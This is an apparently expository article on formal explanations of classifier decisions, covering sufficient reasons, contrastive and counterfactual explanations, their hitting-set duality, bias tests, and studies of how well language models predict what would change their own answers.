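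Only the global and credulous sufficient types exist for every decision. Amgoud and Cooper still conclude that necessary reasons, when they exist, seem to suit people better, because research in cognitive science shows that people prefer short explanations. In their example of a trip to the beach, they count one global necessary reason, the hot weather, and eight global sufficient reasons. But six of the eight are complete instances that contain more than they need, and without those six only two sufficient reasons remain. Amgoud and Cooper also did not test the five types on people.

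### Necessary for refusal, sufficient for approval

Amgoud and Cooper find that nearly all existing counterfactual methods return credulous sufficient reasons. Most look for the closest instance that gets a different decision. Some measure closeness by the number of features changed and others by a numerical distance, but both kinds return a set of new values that flips the decision for the original instance. Amgoud and Cooper place contrastive explanations in the same family, after replacing the features in each explanation with new values that flip the decision.

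So one paper calls a contrastive explanation a necessary reason, and another turns it into a sufficient one. The two labels are compatible because they refer to different outcomes. The applicant's low income and flawed history are together necessary for the refusal, in the sense that changing both would reverse it. A high income and a clean history are together sufficient for approval, given the applicant's other values. Amgoud and Cooper write of a sufficient reason "against" a decision. The sufficient reasons in the previous section are reasons for a decision, as low income is for the refusal, and a set of new values cannot be a reason of that kind.

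The word "credulous" is a useful warning that these explanations can depend on the instance's other features. A high income and a clean history are sufficient for this applicant because the applicant is a resident, and the lender would refuse a non-resident with the same income and history. In the friend example, switching from reading to skiing changes the decision on a freezing day, but on a mild day the classifier would choose the cinema either way.

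Amgoud and Cooper criticize contrastive explanations that name only the features. When features have more than two values, they say, such explanations guarantee that some change would work without specifying which, and are therefore "of no use to a human user". This is too strong, because the applicant can learn from {income, job} that improving either one alone will not be enough, and that the history can stay as it is if both improve. But the explanation could also lead the applicant to take a part-time job, wrongly believing it would help. Adding the witness, or using a general necessary reason, would prevent that mistake.

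They also object to Darwiche and Hirth's proposal to collect the values that appear in every sufficient reason. The collection may be empty, as it is for the loan applicant, and changing all the values in it at once may not flip the decision, as in the example with three yes-or-no features. These are good reasons not to use it as advice on how to get a different decision. We can still use it to answer other questions, such as whether a particular protected feature was needed in every justification of the decision.

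### "Why not this class?"

When a classifier has more than two possible decisions, a person may care which one replaces the original. If a lender can approve an application, refuse it or refer it for manual review, an applicant who asks "why wasn't I approved?" may not be satisfied to learn of a change that would lead only to a review.

Ignatiev and colleagues therefore distinguish basic contrastive explanations, which lead to any other class, from targeted ones, which lead to a chosen class. A targeted explanation replaces f(z) ≠ f(x) in the formula at the start of this section with f(z) = c, where c is the class the person asked about. For example, Amgoud and Cooper's classifier chooses the beach on a hot day with a friend who likes reading. The only basic contrastive explanation is the temperature, because any cooler weather leads to the cinema. The targeted explanation for "why not the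 mountain?" is the temperature and the activity together, because the mountain requires mild weather with climbing or freezing weather with skiing.

Ignatiev and colleagues' procedure for finding a targeted explanation starts by letting every feature vary. It then goes through the features one at a time, fixing each at the instance's value if the chosen class remains possible. The features it cannot fix form a subset-minimal targeted explanation.

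Their theorem relating the two kinds of explanation covers only basic contrastive explanations, but Darwiche and Ji show how to obtain targeted ones from a complete reason as well. They merge all the classes other than c and find the complete reason for the decision "not c". Its prime implicates are the targeted explanations. In their example, an instance with two yes-or-no features belongs to class 2. Changing the first feature moves it to class 1, and changing the second moves it to class 3. Both features are basic contrastive explanations, but only the second explains why the instance is not in class 3.

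Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, argue that a full answer to "why P but not Q?" should give reasons for both outcomes. Their method, which draws on Lipton's account of contrast, can compare two instances and look for the shortest pair of reasons with as much in common as possible. Suppose the loan applicant asks why the lender approved another resident, who has a high income, no job and a clean history. The answer would be that both are residents, but the applicant's low income is sufficient for refusal, while the other's high income and clean history are sufficient for a resident to be approved. *Rethinking Explanations* (2026), which studies contrasts in logical knowledge bases, also looks for an explanation of each outcome such that the two explanations share features.

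The shortest reason for a class does not always give the smallest change needed to reach it. Geibinger and colleagues describe a classifier that labels any bird with a beak pouch a pelican. It labels a bird a seagull if it has no pouch, is small, and has either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. It therefore labels a large white bird with a pouch and webbed feet a pelican. The smallest change that would make this bird a seagull is to remove the pouch and make it small. But the shortest reason for the seagull label is having no pouch, being small, and having a grey wing, so satisfying it would also require changing the wing. When there are only two classes and every feature has two values, the version of their method that looks for the smallest change finds a contrastive explanation with the fewest possible features.

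## How each kind determines the other

The loan decision has two sufficient reasons, {income} and {job, history}, and two contrastive explanations, {income, job} and {income, history}. Each sufficient reason shares a feature with each contrastive explanation. If a pair shared no feature, changing the features in the contrastive explanation could flip the decision while the features in the sufficient reason kept their values. That is impossible because those values guarantee the decision.

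A hitting set of a collection is a set that shares at least one element with every set in the collection. It is minimal if removing any element would leave it sharing nothing with one of them. Ignatiev and colleagues proved that this relation is enough to derive either kind of explanation from the other:

For any instance, the sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

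### Why the theorem is true

The proof starts from a fact in the previous section. The values of a set S of features guarantee the decision exactly when changing the remaining features cannot flip it. The rest takes three steps:

1. The remaining features can flip the decision exactly when they include a whole contrastive explanation. If they can flip it, dropping superfluous features one at a time leads to a contrastive explanation. Conversely, a witness for a contrastive explanation is also a witness for any larger set.
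2. The remaining features include no whole contrastive explanation exactly when S contains at least one feature from each.
3. The sets that guarantee the decision are therefore the hitting sets of the contrastive explanations. The subset-minimal ones must also be the same, which makes the sufficient reasons the minimal hitting sets.

The other half of the theorem has the same proof with the roles exchanged. A set of features can flip the decision exactly when the remaining features do not guarantee that decision, that is, when they contain no whole sufficient reason. This happens exactly when the set includes at least one feature from every sufficient reason.

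The table shows this for the loan applicant. It omits residence, which makes no difference to this refusal.

| Features held fixed | Features free to change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | income, job, history | a flip is possible |
| job | income, history | a flip is possible |
| history | income, job | a flip is possible |
| income | job, history | refusal guaranteed |
| job, history | income | refusal guaranteed |
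| income, job | history | refusal guaranteed |
| income, history | job | refusal guaranteed |
| income, job, history | none | refusal guaranteed |

The subset-minimal sets that guarantee refusal (left column) are {income} and {job, history}. Those that make a flip possible (middle column) are {income, history} and {income, job}.

One can also derive each collection directly from the other. Income alone hits both {income, job} and {income, history}, and a set without income needs both job and history to hit both, which gives the two sufficient reasons. Conversely, a set that hits both {income} and {job, history} must contain income and at least one of job and history, which gives the two contrastive explanations.

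Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, give an example in which the theorem reveals a reason that is easy to miss. Five features can each have the value 0, 1 or 2, and the classifier applies the first of these rules that fits:

- If features 1 and 2 both have the value 1, the decision is negative.
- If feature 3 has a value other than 1, the decision is positive.
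- In all other cases, the decision is negative.

An instance whose features all have the value 1 gets a negative decision, and features 1 and 2 are clearly enough for it. A positive decision requires changing both feature 3 and either feature 1 or feature 2. The contrastive explanations are therefore {1, 3} and {2, 3}, and their minimal hitting sets are {1, 2} and {3}. So feature 3 is enough by itself, although the only rule that mentions it leads to a positive decision.

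The theorem also helps explain why we could not tell the lender from its rival by their Shapley weights. The rival's sufficient reasons are the original lender's contrastive explanations, and vice versa. Suppose we fix the features one at a time and income completes the guarantee. If we free them in the reverse order, income is the first to make a flip possible. Averaged over all orders, a feature therefore gets the same weight whether we count how often it completes a guarantee or how often it first makes a flip possible. Since fixing a set of features guarantees refusal at the rival exactly when freeing that set can flip the refusal at the original lender, the two lenders' weights must match.

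### Reiter's theory of diagnosis

The idea is older than research on explaining classifiers. Ignatiev and colleagues' proof is one line and relies on a result from Reiter's *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (1987), which is about finding the faulty parts of a device. In Reiter's theory, a conflict is a set of components that cannot all be working, given how the device behaves. A diagnosis is a subset-minimal set of components whose failure would explain the behavior. The diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts.

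Suppose one battery powers two bulbs and both bulbs are dark. The battery and the first bulb cannot both be working, nor can the battery and the second bulb. These two pairs are the minimal conflicts. The two diagnoses are a dead battery and two dead bulbs.

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* treats a classifier's decision as a problem of this kind. Features replace the components, and a feature "works" if it keeps its value from the instance. The behavior to explain is a different decision, which is impossible if every feature keeps its value. A minimal conflict is then a sufficient reason, and a diagnosis is a contrastive explanation. The rival lender's refusal has the same structure as the dark bulbs, with income in place of the battery.

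### Necessary and relevant features

A feature is necessary if it appears in every sufficient reason. By the theorem, this holds exactly when changing that feature alone can flip the decision. Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025) prove this directly in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*. If no change to the feature alone flips the decision, the values of the other features guarantee the decision, so some sufficient reason leaves the feature out. If some change to it does flip the decision, no set without the feature can guarantee the decision.

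One can therefore find the necessary features without finding any sufficient reasons, by running the classifier once for each alternative value of each feature. For the loan applicant, there are five alternative values to try: non-resident, high income, part-time job, permanent job and clean history. The lender would refuse the loan in all five cases, so no feature is necessary. Capdevielle and Cifuentes point out that this test is fast even for neural networks if each feature has few possible values. A numeric feature can have infinitely many, but a decision tree only compares it with a limited number of thresholds, so it is enough to try one value from each interval that the thresholds create.

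A feature is relevant, meaning that it appears in some sufficient reason, exactly when it appears in some contrastive explanation. If we remove a feature from a sufficient reason, the smaller set no longer guarantees the decision, so it must miss a contrastive explanation that the full set hit. That explanation must contain the removed feature. The same argument works in the other direction.

Capdevielle and Cifuentes give the example of a decision tree that recommends films. For a 90-minute film from 2005 with a rating of 0.85, the two sufficient reasons are duration with rating and duration with year. Duration is necessary, so changing it alone could flip the recommendation. Rating and year are relevant but not necessary. By the theorem, changing both could flip the recommendation, but changing only one of them could not.

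The theorem also sets a minimum on how many features must change to flip a decision. If two sufficient reasons have no feature in common, flipping the decision requires changing at least one feature in each, as with the loan refusal. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (Darwiche, 2020) defines the robustness of a decision as the smallest number of features that must change to flip it, which is the size of its smallest contrastive explanation. The loan refusal has a robustness of two. Darwiche compares two neural networks that distinguish the digits 1 and 2 in 256-pixel images, with accuracies of 98.2% and 96.9%. Their average robustness over all possible black-and-white images was 11.77 and 3.62 pixels, respectively.

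### Testing a decision for bias

The proof of the theorem applies to any set of features, minimal or not. This is why Darwiche and Hirth's test for a biased decision works: changing only protected features can flip a decision exactly when those features hit every sufficient reason. The sufficient reasons need not all contain the same protected feature, as another of their admissions examples shows. A classifier admits applicants with good grades if they passed the entrance exam, are male or come from a rich hometown. Sex and hometown are protected. These five applicants all have good grades:

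| Applicant | Exam | Sex | Hometown | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | failed | male | rich | admitted |
| Heather | failed | female | rich | admitted |
| Scott | failed | male | not rich | admitted |
| Nancy | failed | female | not rich | rejected |
| Lisa | passed | female | rich | admitted |

Bob has two sufficient reasons for admission, good grades with being male and good grades with a rich hometown. Each contains a protected feature, so his admission is biased. But neither protected feature is necessary. Changing only Bob's sex gives Heather's application and changing only his hometown gives Scott's, and the classifier admits both. Changing both features gives Nancy's application, which the classifier rejects. Testing for bias by changing one protected feature at a time would therefore miss it in Bob's case.

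Lisa's admission is not biased, because good grades and a passed exam are enough for it. But her other sufficient reason is good grades and a rich hometown so, as in Robin's case, the classifier must make biased decisions about someone else.

We can use contrastive explanations to find such a person. One of Lisa's is {exam, hometown}. If we change only the exam result, we get Heather's application, which still leads to admission because the explanation is minimal. If we then change the hometown, we get Nancy's, which leads to rejection. Heather and Nancy differ only in hometown, so Heather's admission is biased. The same method works for any contrastive explanation that contains a protected feature, as long as we change the other features to the witness's values first and the protected feature last.

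Much less follows if the explanations of a single decision contain no protected features. If residence were a protected feature, neither kind of explanation for the loan refusal would suggest a problem, even though the lender refuses every non-resident.

### Why one explanation of each kind is not enough

The theorem relates complete collections of explanations, but people usually receive only one or a few. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that low income was enough for refusal, and that a high income and a clean history would have led to approval. A stricter lender that approves only residents with a high income and a clean history could truthfully give the same explanations. At the stricter lender, the flawed history was also enough for refusal, and a permanent job would not make up for it. The applicant cannot tell from the two explanations which rule the lender uses.

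A single explanation still gives some information about the other kind. If low income was enough for refusal, every set of changes that flips the decision must include a change in income. If changing income and history can flip the refusal, every sufficient reason must include at least one of them.

Giving someone a complete collection is realistic for some models. Ignatiev and colleagues used the theorem to list every explanation of both kinds for models trained on six public datasets. A model of Lending Club loans averaged 1.8 sufficient reasons and 2.0 contrastive explanations per decision, while a model trained on German credit data averaged 59.2 and 66.8.

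Even complete collections can leave out something the applicant needs to know, because the theorem concerns only which features each explanation contains. If a more lenient lender treated a part-time job like a permanent one, the applicant's sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations would contain the same features as before, so neither collection would show whether a part-time job helps. General sufficient reasons, which can list several values for a feature, would show this, because only the original lender's would mention a part-time job. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* shows that widening the values in this way leaves the features in each explanation unchanged, so the theorem still applies.

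### Where the theorem does not apply

The theorem concerns explanations of a single decision. Geibinger and colleagues note that it has no direct counterpart for general rules about a classifier, because a contrastive explanation starts from an actual case and changes it. General rules are still related in another way, because any set of values that guarantees refusal must contradict any set that guarantees approval. Otherwise, an applicant could match both. For example, "no job and a flawed history" contradicts "resident, high income and clean history" because an applicant's history can't be both flawed and clean.

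The theorem also fails for targeted explanations. In Amgoud and Cooper's example, the answer to "why not the mountain?" was temperature and activity together. If we applied the theorem to that answer, activity alone would be a sufficient reason for choosing the beach, but on a mild day the classifier's output for a friend who likes reading is the cinema.

Darwiche and Ji's method of merging the other classes avoids this error because it uses the reasons the classifier did not choose the mountain instead of the reasons it chose the beach. Hot weather and a friend who likes reading each rule out the mountain, so the only minimal hitting set is temperature and activity together, which is the right answer. When a classifier has only two classes, the reasons for choosing one are the same as the reasons for not choosing the other.

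Another connection between the two kinds also holds for a chosen class. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) prove that for any contrastive explanation and any of its witnesses, there is a sufficient reason for the witness's decision that includes all the changed features. For the loan applicant, one witness is a resident with a high income, no job and a clean history. The sufficient reason for approving this person consists of income and history, which the applicant has to change, and residence, which has to stay the same. Any resident with a high income and a clean history is approved, with or without a job.

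## Counterfactual explanations that state new values

The contrastive explanation {income, job} doesn't specify which job the loan applicant would need. A counterfactual explanation gives the new values, such as a high income and a permanent job. For numeric features, these values contain most of the information. An applicant who learns only that a different income could change the decision doesn't know whether they need another £500 or another £50,000.

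Any one decision has many true counterfactual explanations. If an income of £45,000 would have secured a loan, £60,000 would normally have done so too. Wachter and colleagues therefore look for new values that are as close as possible to the old ones, which requires a measure of closeness.

### Searching for the closest point

The method needs a classifier that calculates a numeric score before it decides. Let f stand for this score, x for the instance, x′ for a candidate with new values, and y′ for the desired score. The method solves:

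> minimize over x′, and maximize over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared difference penalizes missing the desired score, and the distance d(x, x′) keeps the candidate near the original instance. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the distance. Maximizing over λ makes the penalty for any miss infinite, so the exact solution is the closest point with exactly the desired score. A program approximates this by starting with a small λ and raising it, solving for x′ again each time, until the score is close enough.

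Suppose a lender gives one point for every £1,000 of income and three points for every year in the current job, and approves anyone with at least 51 points. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and two years in the job has 36 points. If a change of £10,000 in income or two years in the job counts as one unit of distance, one unit adds ten points through income but only six through time in the job. The program's best candidate therefore changes only income, by an amount that depends on λ.

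| λ | New income | Score | Penalty | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | £30,000 | 36 | 0.225 | 0 |
| 0.01 | £40,000 | 46 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.1 | £44,500 | 50.5 | 0.025 | 1.45 |
| 1 | £44,950 | 50.95 | 0.0025 | 1.495 |

When λ is 0.001, the penalty for missing the target is so small that the best candidate is the unchanged applicant. When λ is 1, the candidate is £50 short of the £45,000 that approval requires. It stays slightly short however large λ becomes, because the last few pounds would add more to the distance than they would take off the penalty. A lender using this method should therefore aim a little above its threshold, or run the classifier on the result before reporting it.

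The method uses the score because a yes or no doesn't show a program which small changes to the data would help. With a neural network, the program can calculate which small changes would bring the score closer to the target, make them, and repeat until nothing improves. Training a network works in much the same way, except that the program adjusts the network's internal weights instead of the data. The search can get stuck at a point that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the best result.

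### How the choice of distance changes the answer

The applicant with 36 points could also reach 51 by staying in the job for five more years, or by combining a smaller raise with a shorter wait. Which of these is closest depends on the distance measure.

| Distance (income in thousands of pounds, job in years) | Closest change that brings approval |
|---|---|
| Sum of the changes | five more years in the job |
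| Sum of the squared changes | £1,500 more income and four and a half more years |
| Sum of the changes, with £10,000 counting the same as two years | £15,000 more income |

Squaring favors small changes to many features, since one large change becomes very expensive. A plain sum tends to favor changing few features, which makes the explanation easier to understand. Wachter and colleagues suggest a weighted sum as a sensible first choice:

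> d(x, x′) = the sum over all features k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which is the median of the distances between each person's value and the median value. A feature that varies widely between people can then change a lot without making the candidate count as distant, and a few extreme values in the data hardly affect the result.

They compared distances on a neural network that predicts the first-year grades of US law students from their race, earlier grade point average and score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. Models trained on these data are biased against Black students. For each student, they asked what would have led to an average prediction. The answers for one Black student with a below-average prediction were as follows.

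| | Grade point average | LSAT | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual values | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black |
| Squared changes | 5.3 | 28.9 | white |
| Squared changes, scaled by each feature's spread | 3.4 | 33.4 | white |
| Weighted sum | 3.3 | 33.5 | white |

Grade point averages cover a much narrower range than LSAT scores, so without scaling, a rise of two grade points counted as a small change. The search therefore gave this student an average of 5.3, above the usual maximum of 4. It also treated race as a number at first and gave the student a race of −0.3, although the data allow only 0 and 1. Wachter and colleagues corrected the race problem by running the search once with each permitted value and keeping the closer result.

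These answers show that the network's prediction for this student depended on race. The counterfactuals for the white students in the same sample left race unchanged, but Wachter and colleagues warn against concluding that race was irrelevant to the predictions for those students, because a counterfactual describes only some of the facts on which a decision depends.

A close counterfactual may also be unrealistic. The same kind of search finds adversarial perturbations, changes to an image that a person can barely see but that make a network mislabel it. Wachter and colleagues think this happens because the altered images lie just outside the range of real ones. They consider it at least as important for a counterfactual to be possible as for it to be close.

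### More than one counterfactual

The closest counterfactual may require a change the person cannot make. The loan applicant, for example, may need years to clear a flawed history but be able to find a permanent job much sooner. Wachter and colleagues therefore favor giving people several counterfactuals. Their method can supply some without extra work, because searches from different random starting points often end at different counterfactuals.

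DiCE (2020), short for Diverse Counterfactual Explanations, searches for a set of counterfactuals that are close to the instance but differ from one another. Growing Spheres (2017) looks for a nearby counterfactual without using the classifier's scores. It samples random points in a thin shell around the instance and runs the classifier on them. If they all get the original decision, it moves on to the next shell outward. Once it finds a point with a different decision, it tries to restore as many features as possible to their original values.

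All three methods return individual points. Each point shows that one combination of values leads to a different decision, but not which of those values matter or whether the decision would still be different if the person's other circumstances changed in the meantime.

### When all the closest alternatives count

The best-known account of what makes a counterfactual statement true comes from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973), who compared possible worlds by their similarity to the actual one. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev and colleagues use a version in which "if A had been true, B would have been true" holds when B is true in all the closest worlds where A is true. They treat a classifier's instances as the worlds and, following a logical framework by Liu and Lorini (2023), measure the distance between two instances by the number of features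 on which they differ.

It is true that the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had had a high income and a clean history, because the closest instance with both is still a resident without a job, and the lender approves that person. It is false that the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had had a high income and a job of some kind. Two instances are equally close in that case, one with a part-time job and one with a permanent job, and the lender refuses the person with the part-time job. The set {income, job} is still a contrastive explanation, because that requires only one witness, and the person with the permanent job is one.

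A closest-world explanation lists all the closest instances that get a different decision. There are two for the loan applicant, and together they give:

> income high AND (history clean OR job permanent)

This answer is fuller than any single point, but it leaves out residence because the applicant's own value stays in place. A reader could therefore miss that the lender would refuse a non-resident who fits the description. The answer can also be very long. To produce it, a program must find every contrastive explanation of the smallest size and every witness for each. If a feature is numeric, there may be infinitely many witnesses. For example, if any income above £45,000 brings approval, then £45,001 and £1 million are equally close by this measure, since both change one feature.

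### Conjunctive counterfactuals

Ignatiev and colleagues propose a shorter explanation that still covers more than one point. A conjunctive counterfactual has three parts:

- the changed features, C
- a witness w, which differs from the instance x only on features in C
- the support K, a set of other features that keep their values from x

With f standing for the decision again, the three parts must satisfy:

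> for every instance z, if zᵢ = wᵢ for every feature i in C, and zᵢ = xᵢ for every feature i in K, then f(z) ≠ f(x)

The features outside C and K are free, meaning the decision differs from the original whatever values they take. C must be subset-minimal. In the targeted version, which is the one computed, f(z) must equal a particular class.

For the loan applicant, one conjunctive counterfactual changes income and history, with residence as the support and job free. A high income and a clean history would bring approval as long as the applicant remains a resident, whatever happens to their job. The other changes income and job, specifying a permanent job, with residence again as the support and history free. In each case, the new values and the support together are a global sufficient reason in the sense of Amgoud and Cooper.

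The support can be empty. In the example of the classifier that decides where to take a friend, changing the day from freezing to hot makes the classifier choose the beach, whatever the friend likes to do.

The possible sets of changed features are exactly the contrastive explanations. Given a contrastive explanation and its witness, putting every other feature into the support always satisfies the definition, but the guarantee then covers only the witness. The new definition adds the chance to find a smaller support, and its practical value depends on how small that support is.

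The algorithm finds a contrastive explanation first and then a sufficient reason for the witness:

1. Start with all features free to change, and any instance that gets a different decision as the witness.
2. Take each feature in turn and check whether a different decision is still possible when that feature has its original value. If it is, restore the value and update the witness. The features that remain are the changed features.
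3. Optionally, look for a better witness that differs from the original instance only on these features.
4. Fix all the values of the witness. Take each unchanged feature in turn and check whether the witness's decision is guaranteed without it. If it is, free the feature.
5. Return the changed features, the witness, and the unchanged features that are still fixed, which are the support.

The table follows the algorithm for the loan applicant, without the optional step.

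| Feature | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Residence | Is approval possible for a resident? | yes, restore it |
| Income | Is approval possible with a low income? | no, it must change |
| Job | Is approval possible with no job? | yes, restore it |
| History | Is approval possible with a flawed history? | no, it must change |
| Residence | Is approval guaranteed whatever the residence? | no, keep it as support |
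| Job | Is approval guaranteed whatever the job? | yes, free it |

Step 4 skips the changed features because the guarantee always depends on them. If the witness's decision were guaranteed without one of them, that feature could go back to its original value without affecting the new decision. The flip would then have required fewer changes, which step 2 has already ruled out. The algorithm needs at most one check per feature in step 2 and one per unchanged feature in step 4, though a single check can be slow on a large model. Testing the features in a different order can produce different explanations.

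### How well they work in practice

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the algorithm on 21 public datasets with between 7 and 60 features. They trained an ensemble of decision trees and a small neural network with two hidden layers on each dataset, and explained the same 3,755 predictions for both kinds of model. Exact solvers carried out the checks. The algorithm finished every time, averaging 2.1 seconds for the tree ensembles and 0.3 seconds for the networks.

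Listing all the closest alternatives was possible only for the tree ensembles, whose thresholds divide each numeric feature into a limited number of intervals. Even then, listing them hit a five-minute time limit for 428 of the 3,755 predictions. The other 3,327 had between 1 and 17,697 closest alternatives, with a median of 19, which is already more than most people would want to read.

They also compared the algorithm with the three methods that return single points.

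| Method | Average number of features changed (trees / networks) | Predictions with a valid result (trees / networks) | Average time in seconds (trees / networks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive counterfactuals | 1.97 / 2.06 | 100% / 100% | 2.1 / 0.3 |
| DiCE | 2.31 / 2.08 | 99.97% / 100% | 0.5 / 0.4 |
| Growing Spheres | 3.51 / 9.84 | 100% / 98.3% | 5.5 / 27.6 |
| Wachter and colleagues | 20.6 / 20.1 | 92.2% / 89.4% | 41.1 / 4.2 |

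The comparison puts the method of Wachter and colleagues at the greatest disadvantage, because that method minimizes the total size of the changes instead of the number of features changed. The software used in the test also searched for a point that the model would assign to the new class with a probability of 1, which is much higher than a change of class requires. DiCE was the closest competitor. For the networks, it changed fewer features than the conjunctive counterfactual in about a fifth of cases, which is possible because the algorithm's sets of changed features are subset-minimal but not always the smallest.

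A program can also add a guarantee to a single point by computing a sufficient reason for its decision. When Ignatiev and colleagues did this for DiCE's results on tree ensembles, the reason did not include at least one of the changed features in 22.6% of cases. In those cases, someone who followed DiCE's suggestion would have changed at least one feature unnecessarily.

The guarantee leaves more features free for tree ensembles than for networks. For tree ensembles, 58% of features were free on average, or 49% counting only features that the model uses. For networks, only 17% were free, and in 22% of cases the guarantee covered only the witness. Many of these witnesses lay almost exactly on the boundary between two decisions, where nearly any further change could reverse the result. Moving them away from the boundary in step 3 raised the share of free features to 22% and nearly halved the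 share of explanations that covered only the witness.

The median explanation for a network had one changed feature and a support of 17. Telling an applicant to change one feature and keep 17 others the same is accurate but no longer short. If a lender left out the support to save space, the applicant would again receive only a single point.

### Language models that explain their own answers

A language model can also act as a classifier. A lender could describe an applicant in a prompt, ask for a yes or no, and then ask the same model what would have changed its answer. The reply doesn't come from a search or proof, though it may look like any other counterfactual explanation. The lender can test whether it is valid by giving the model the altered description in a new conversation.

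Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, also tested whether the changes were as small as possible. They asked seven models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient has heart disease. The descriptions had two to four features, which allowed 1,600 to 1,936 possible instances per task. They ran each model on every instance, so they knew exactly which changes would flip its answers.

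When simply asked for a counterfactual, the models usually gave one that flipped the answer but changed far too much. OpenAI's o3 flipped the answer every time, but on average it went further than necessary by 16% of the full range of the data on the income task, 42% on house prices and 50% on heart disease. When it had to make a house expensive, it chose the largest possible value of every feature 46% of the time. Across all models and tasks, only 2.9% of the replies changed the input as little as possible.

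When asked explicitly for the smallest change, the models made the opposite mistake and often proposed changes that were too small. On the income task, the average share of replies that flipped the answer fell from 97% to 36%. Across all tasks, the share of replies that gave a smallest possible change rose to 14.9%, and no model exceeded 32% on any task. An applicant who relied on these replies would often be refused again, while one who relied on the replies given without the explicit request might do much more than necessary.

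Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures. When they reworded one model's prompt in 50 ways, 91% of its failed counterfactuals failed under every wording, so unstable answers were not the main problem. Arithmetic was not the main problem either, since o3 always picked the closest of four options in a separate test. They then read 30 samples of written reasoning by a version of DeepSeek-R1. The model compared distances correctly, but it wrote about the classifier as if it were another system and never tried to predict its own answer. Telling it to predict its own answer raised the share of valid replies only from 21% to 23%. They suggest that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a different conversation.

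The new conversation is essential to the test. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven models on tasks that included hypothetical loan decisions and school mathematics. In one case, they asked a model that had correctly answered 16 to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25. The correct answer to the revised problem was 22, and the model answered 26. Most models gave the intended answer to fewer than a tenth of their revised mathematics problems. The rate rose sharply when the models could still see the earlier exchange, which suggests that they were then partly repeating the number they had been asked for.

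In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to edit film reviews and short passages so that the models' own classifications would change, and larger models succeeded more often. On the reviews, the success rate rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest. Across the whole study, each doubling in model size went with an increase of about 12 percentage points. Because nobody can list every possible film review, the researchers could measure how much of the original text survived, but not whether a smaller edit would have worked. Asking the models to name the words responsible for the classification before editing usually made the edits smaller, but no more likely to change the classification.

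Newer models still misjudge simple cases. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) added a misleading sentence to a mathematics problem that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had both solved correctly. GPT-5.5 then answered wrongly in nine of ten attempts, and Gemini in all ten. When asked separately whether the edit would change their answer, both models said no. This question is easier than the applicant's, because the model only has to judge an edit someone else wrote.

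Training can improve these predictions. Zeng and colleagues rewarded models for correctly predicting their own behavior, and average scores rose for all three model families they trained. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models on experiments with real user conversations. In one experiment, a model usually misstated the range of a programming function when its inputs were named "max" and "min", but almost never did so when they were renamed "a" and "b". After training, the models were better at predicting the effects of such edits, including on prompts from a source not used in training.

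Zeng and colleagues found that a Qwen model could predict a Llama model's behavior better than the Llama model itself did. Even when a model accurately states what would change its answer, the statement may therefore be an educated guess based on how language models behave in general rather than self-knowledge.

A lender can check such guesses by running the model on each proposed change. *iFlip* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly revises an edit using feedback, including the model's confidence and the words that most influenced its answer. The method balanced flipping the answer with keeping the edit small better than three earlier methods did. Repeated revision is unnecessary when there are only a few features. If a lender's language model saw only the four features in the loan example, the lender could run it on all 24 instances and pick the closest approvals.

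## Finding and counting explanations

An exact explanation is a claim about every instance that shares certain values with the one being explained. The loan example has only 24 instances, but 60 yes-or-no features allow more than a billion billion. Programs therefore use a solver, which takes a list of conditions and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist. To explain a refusal, the program gives the solver a logical description of the classifier, the feature values to hold fixed, and the condition that the decision is approval. If the solver finds a solution, that solution is a witness. If it proves that none exists, the fixed values guarantee refusal.

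### One explanation at a time

A deletion algorithm finds a sufficient reason by asking the solver one question per feature:

1. Fix every feature at the instance's value.
2. Free the next feature and ask whether a different decision is now possible.
3. If the answer is no, leave the feature free. If it is yes, fix the feature again for good.
4. After the last feature, return the features that are still fixed.

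To find a contrastive explanation, the program works in the opposite direction:

1. Free every feature.
2. Fix the next feature at the instance's value and ask whether a different decision is still possible.
3. If the answer is yes, leave the feature fixed. If it is no, free the feature again for good.
4. After the last feature, return the features that are still free.

The table runs both algorithms on the loan applicant, starting with history and ending with residence.

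| Feature | Free it: is approval possible? | Result | Fix it: is approval still possible? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | no | leave free | yes | leave fixed |
| Job | no | leave free | no | free again |
| Income | yes | fix again | no | free again |
| Residence | no | leave free | yes | leave fixed |

The sufficient reason is {income} and the contrastive explanation is {income, job}. In the reverse order, the same algorithms return {job, history} and {income, history}.

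Features tested late are more likely to end up in the explanation, because the program discards whatever it can along the way. Whoever sets the order can get any explanation by putting its features last, since the program will then discard all the others and keep these. If the order is random, the loan applicant gets {income} two times in three and {job, history} otherwise, while the two contrastive explanations are equally likely.

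Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, run the first algorithm with a verifier, a solver built for neural networks. In their toy network with three yes-or-no inputs, either the third input alone or the first two together are sufficient for one decision. A program that tests the third input first will miss the shorter, one-input reason.

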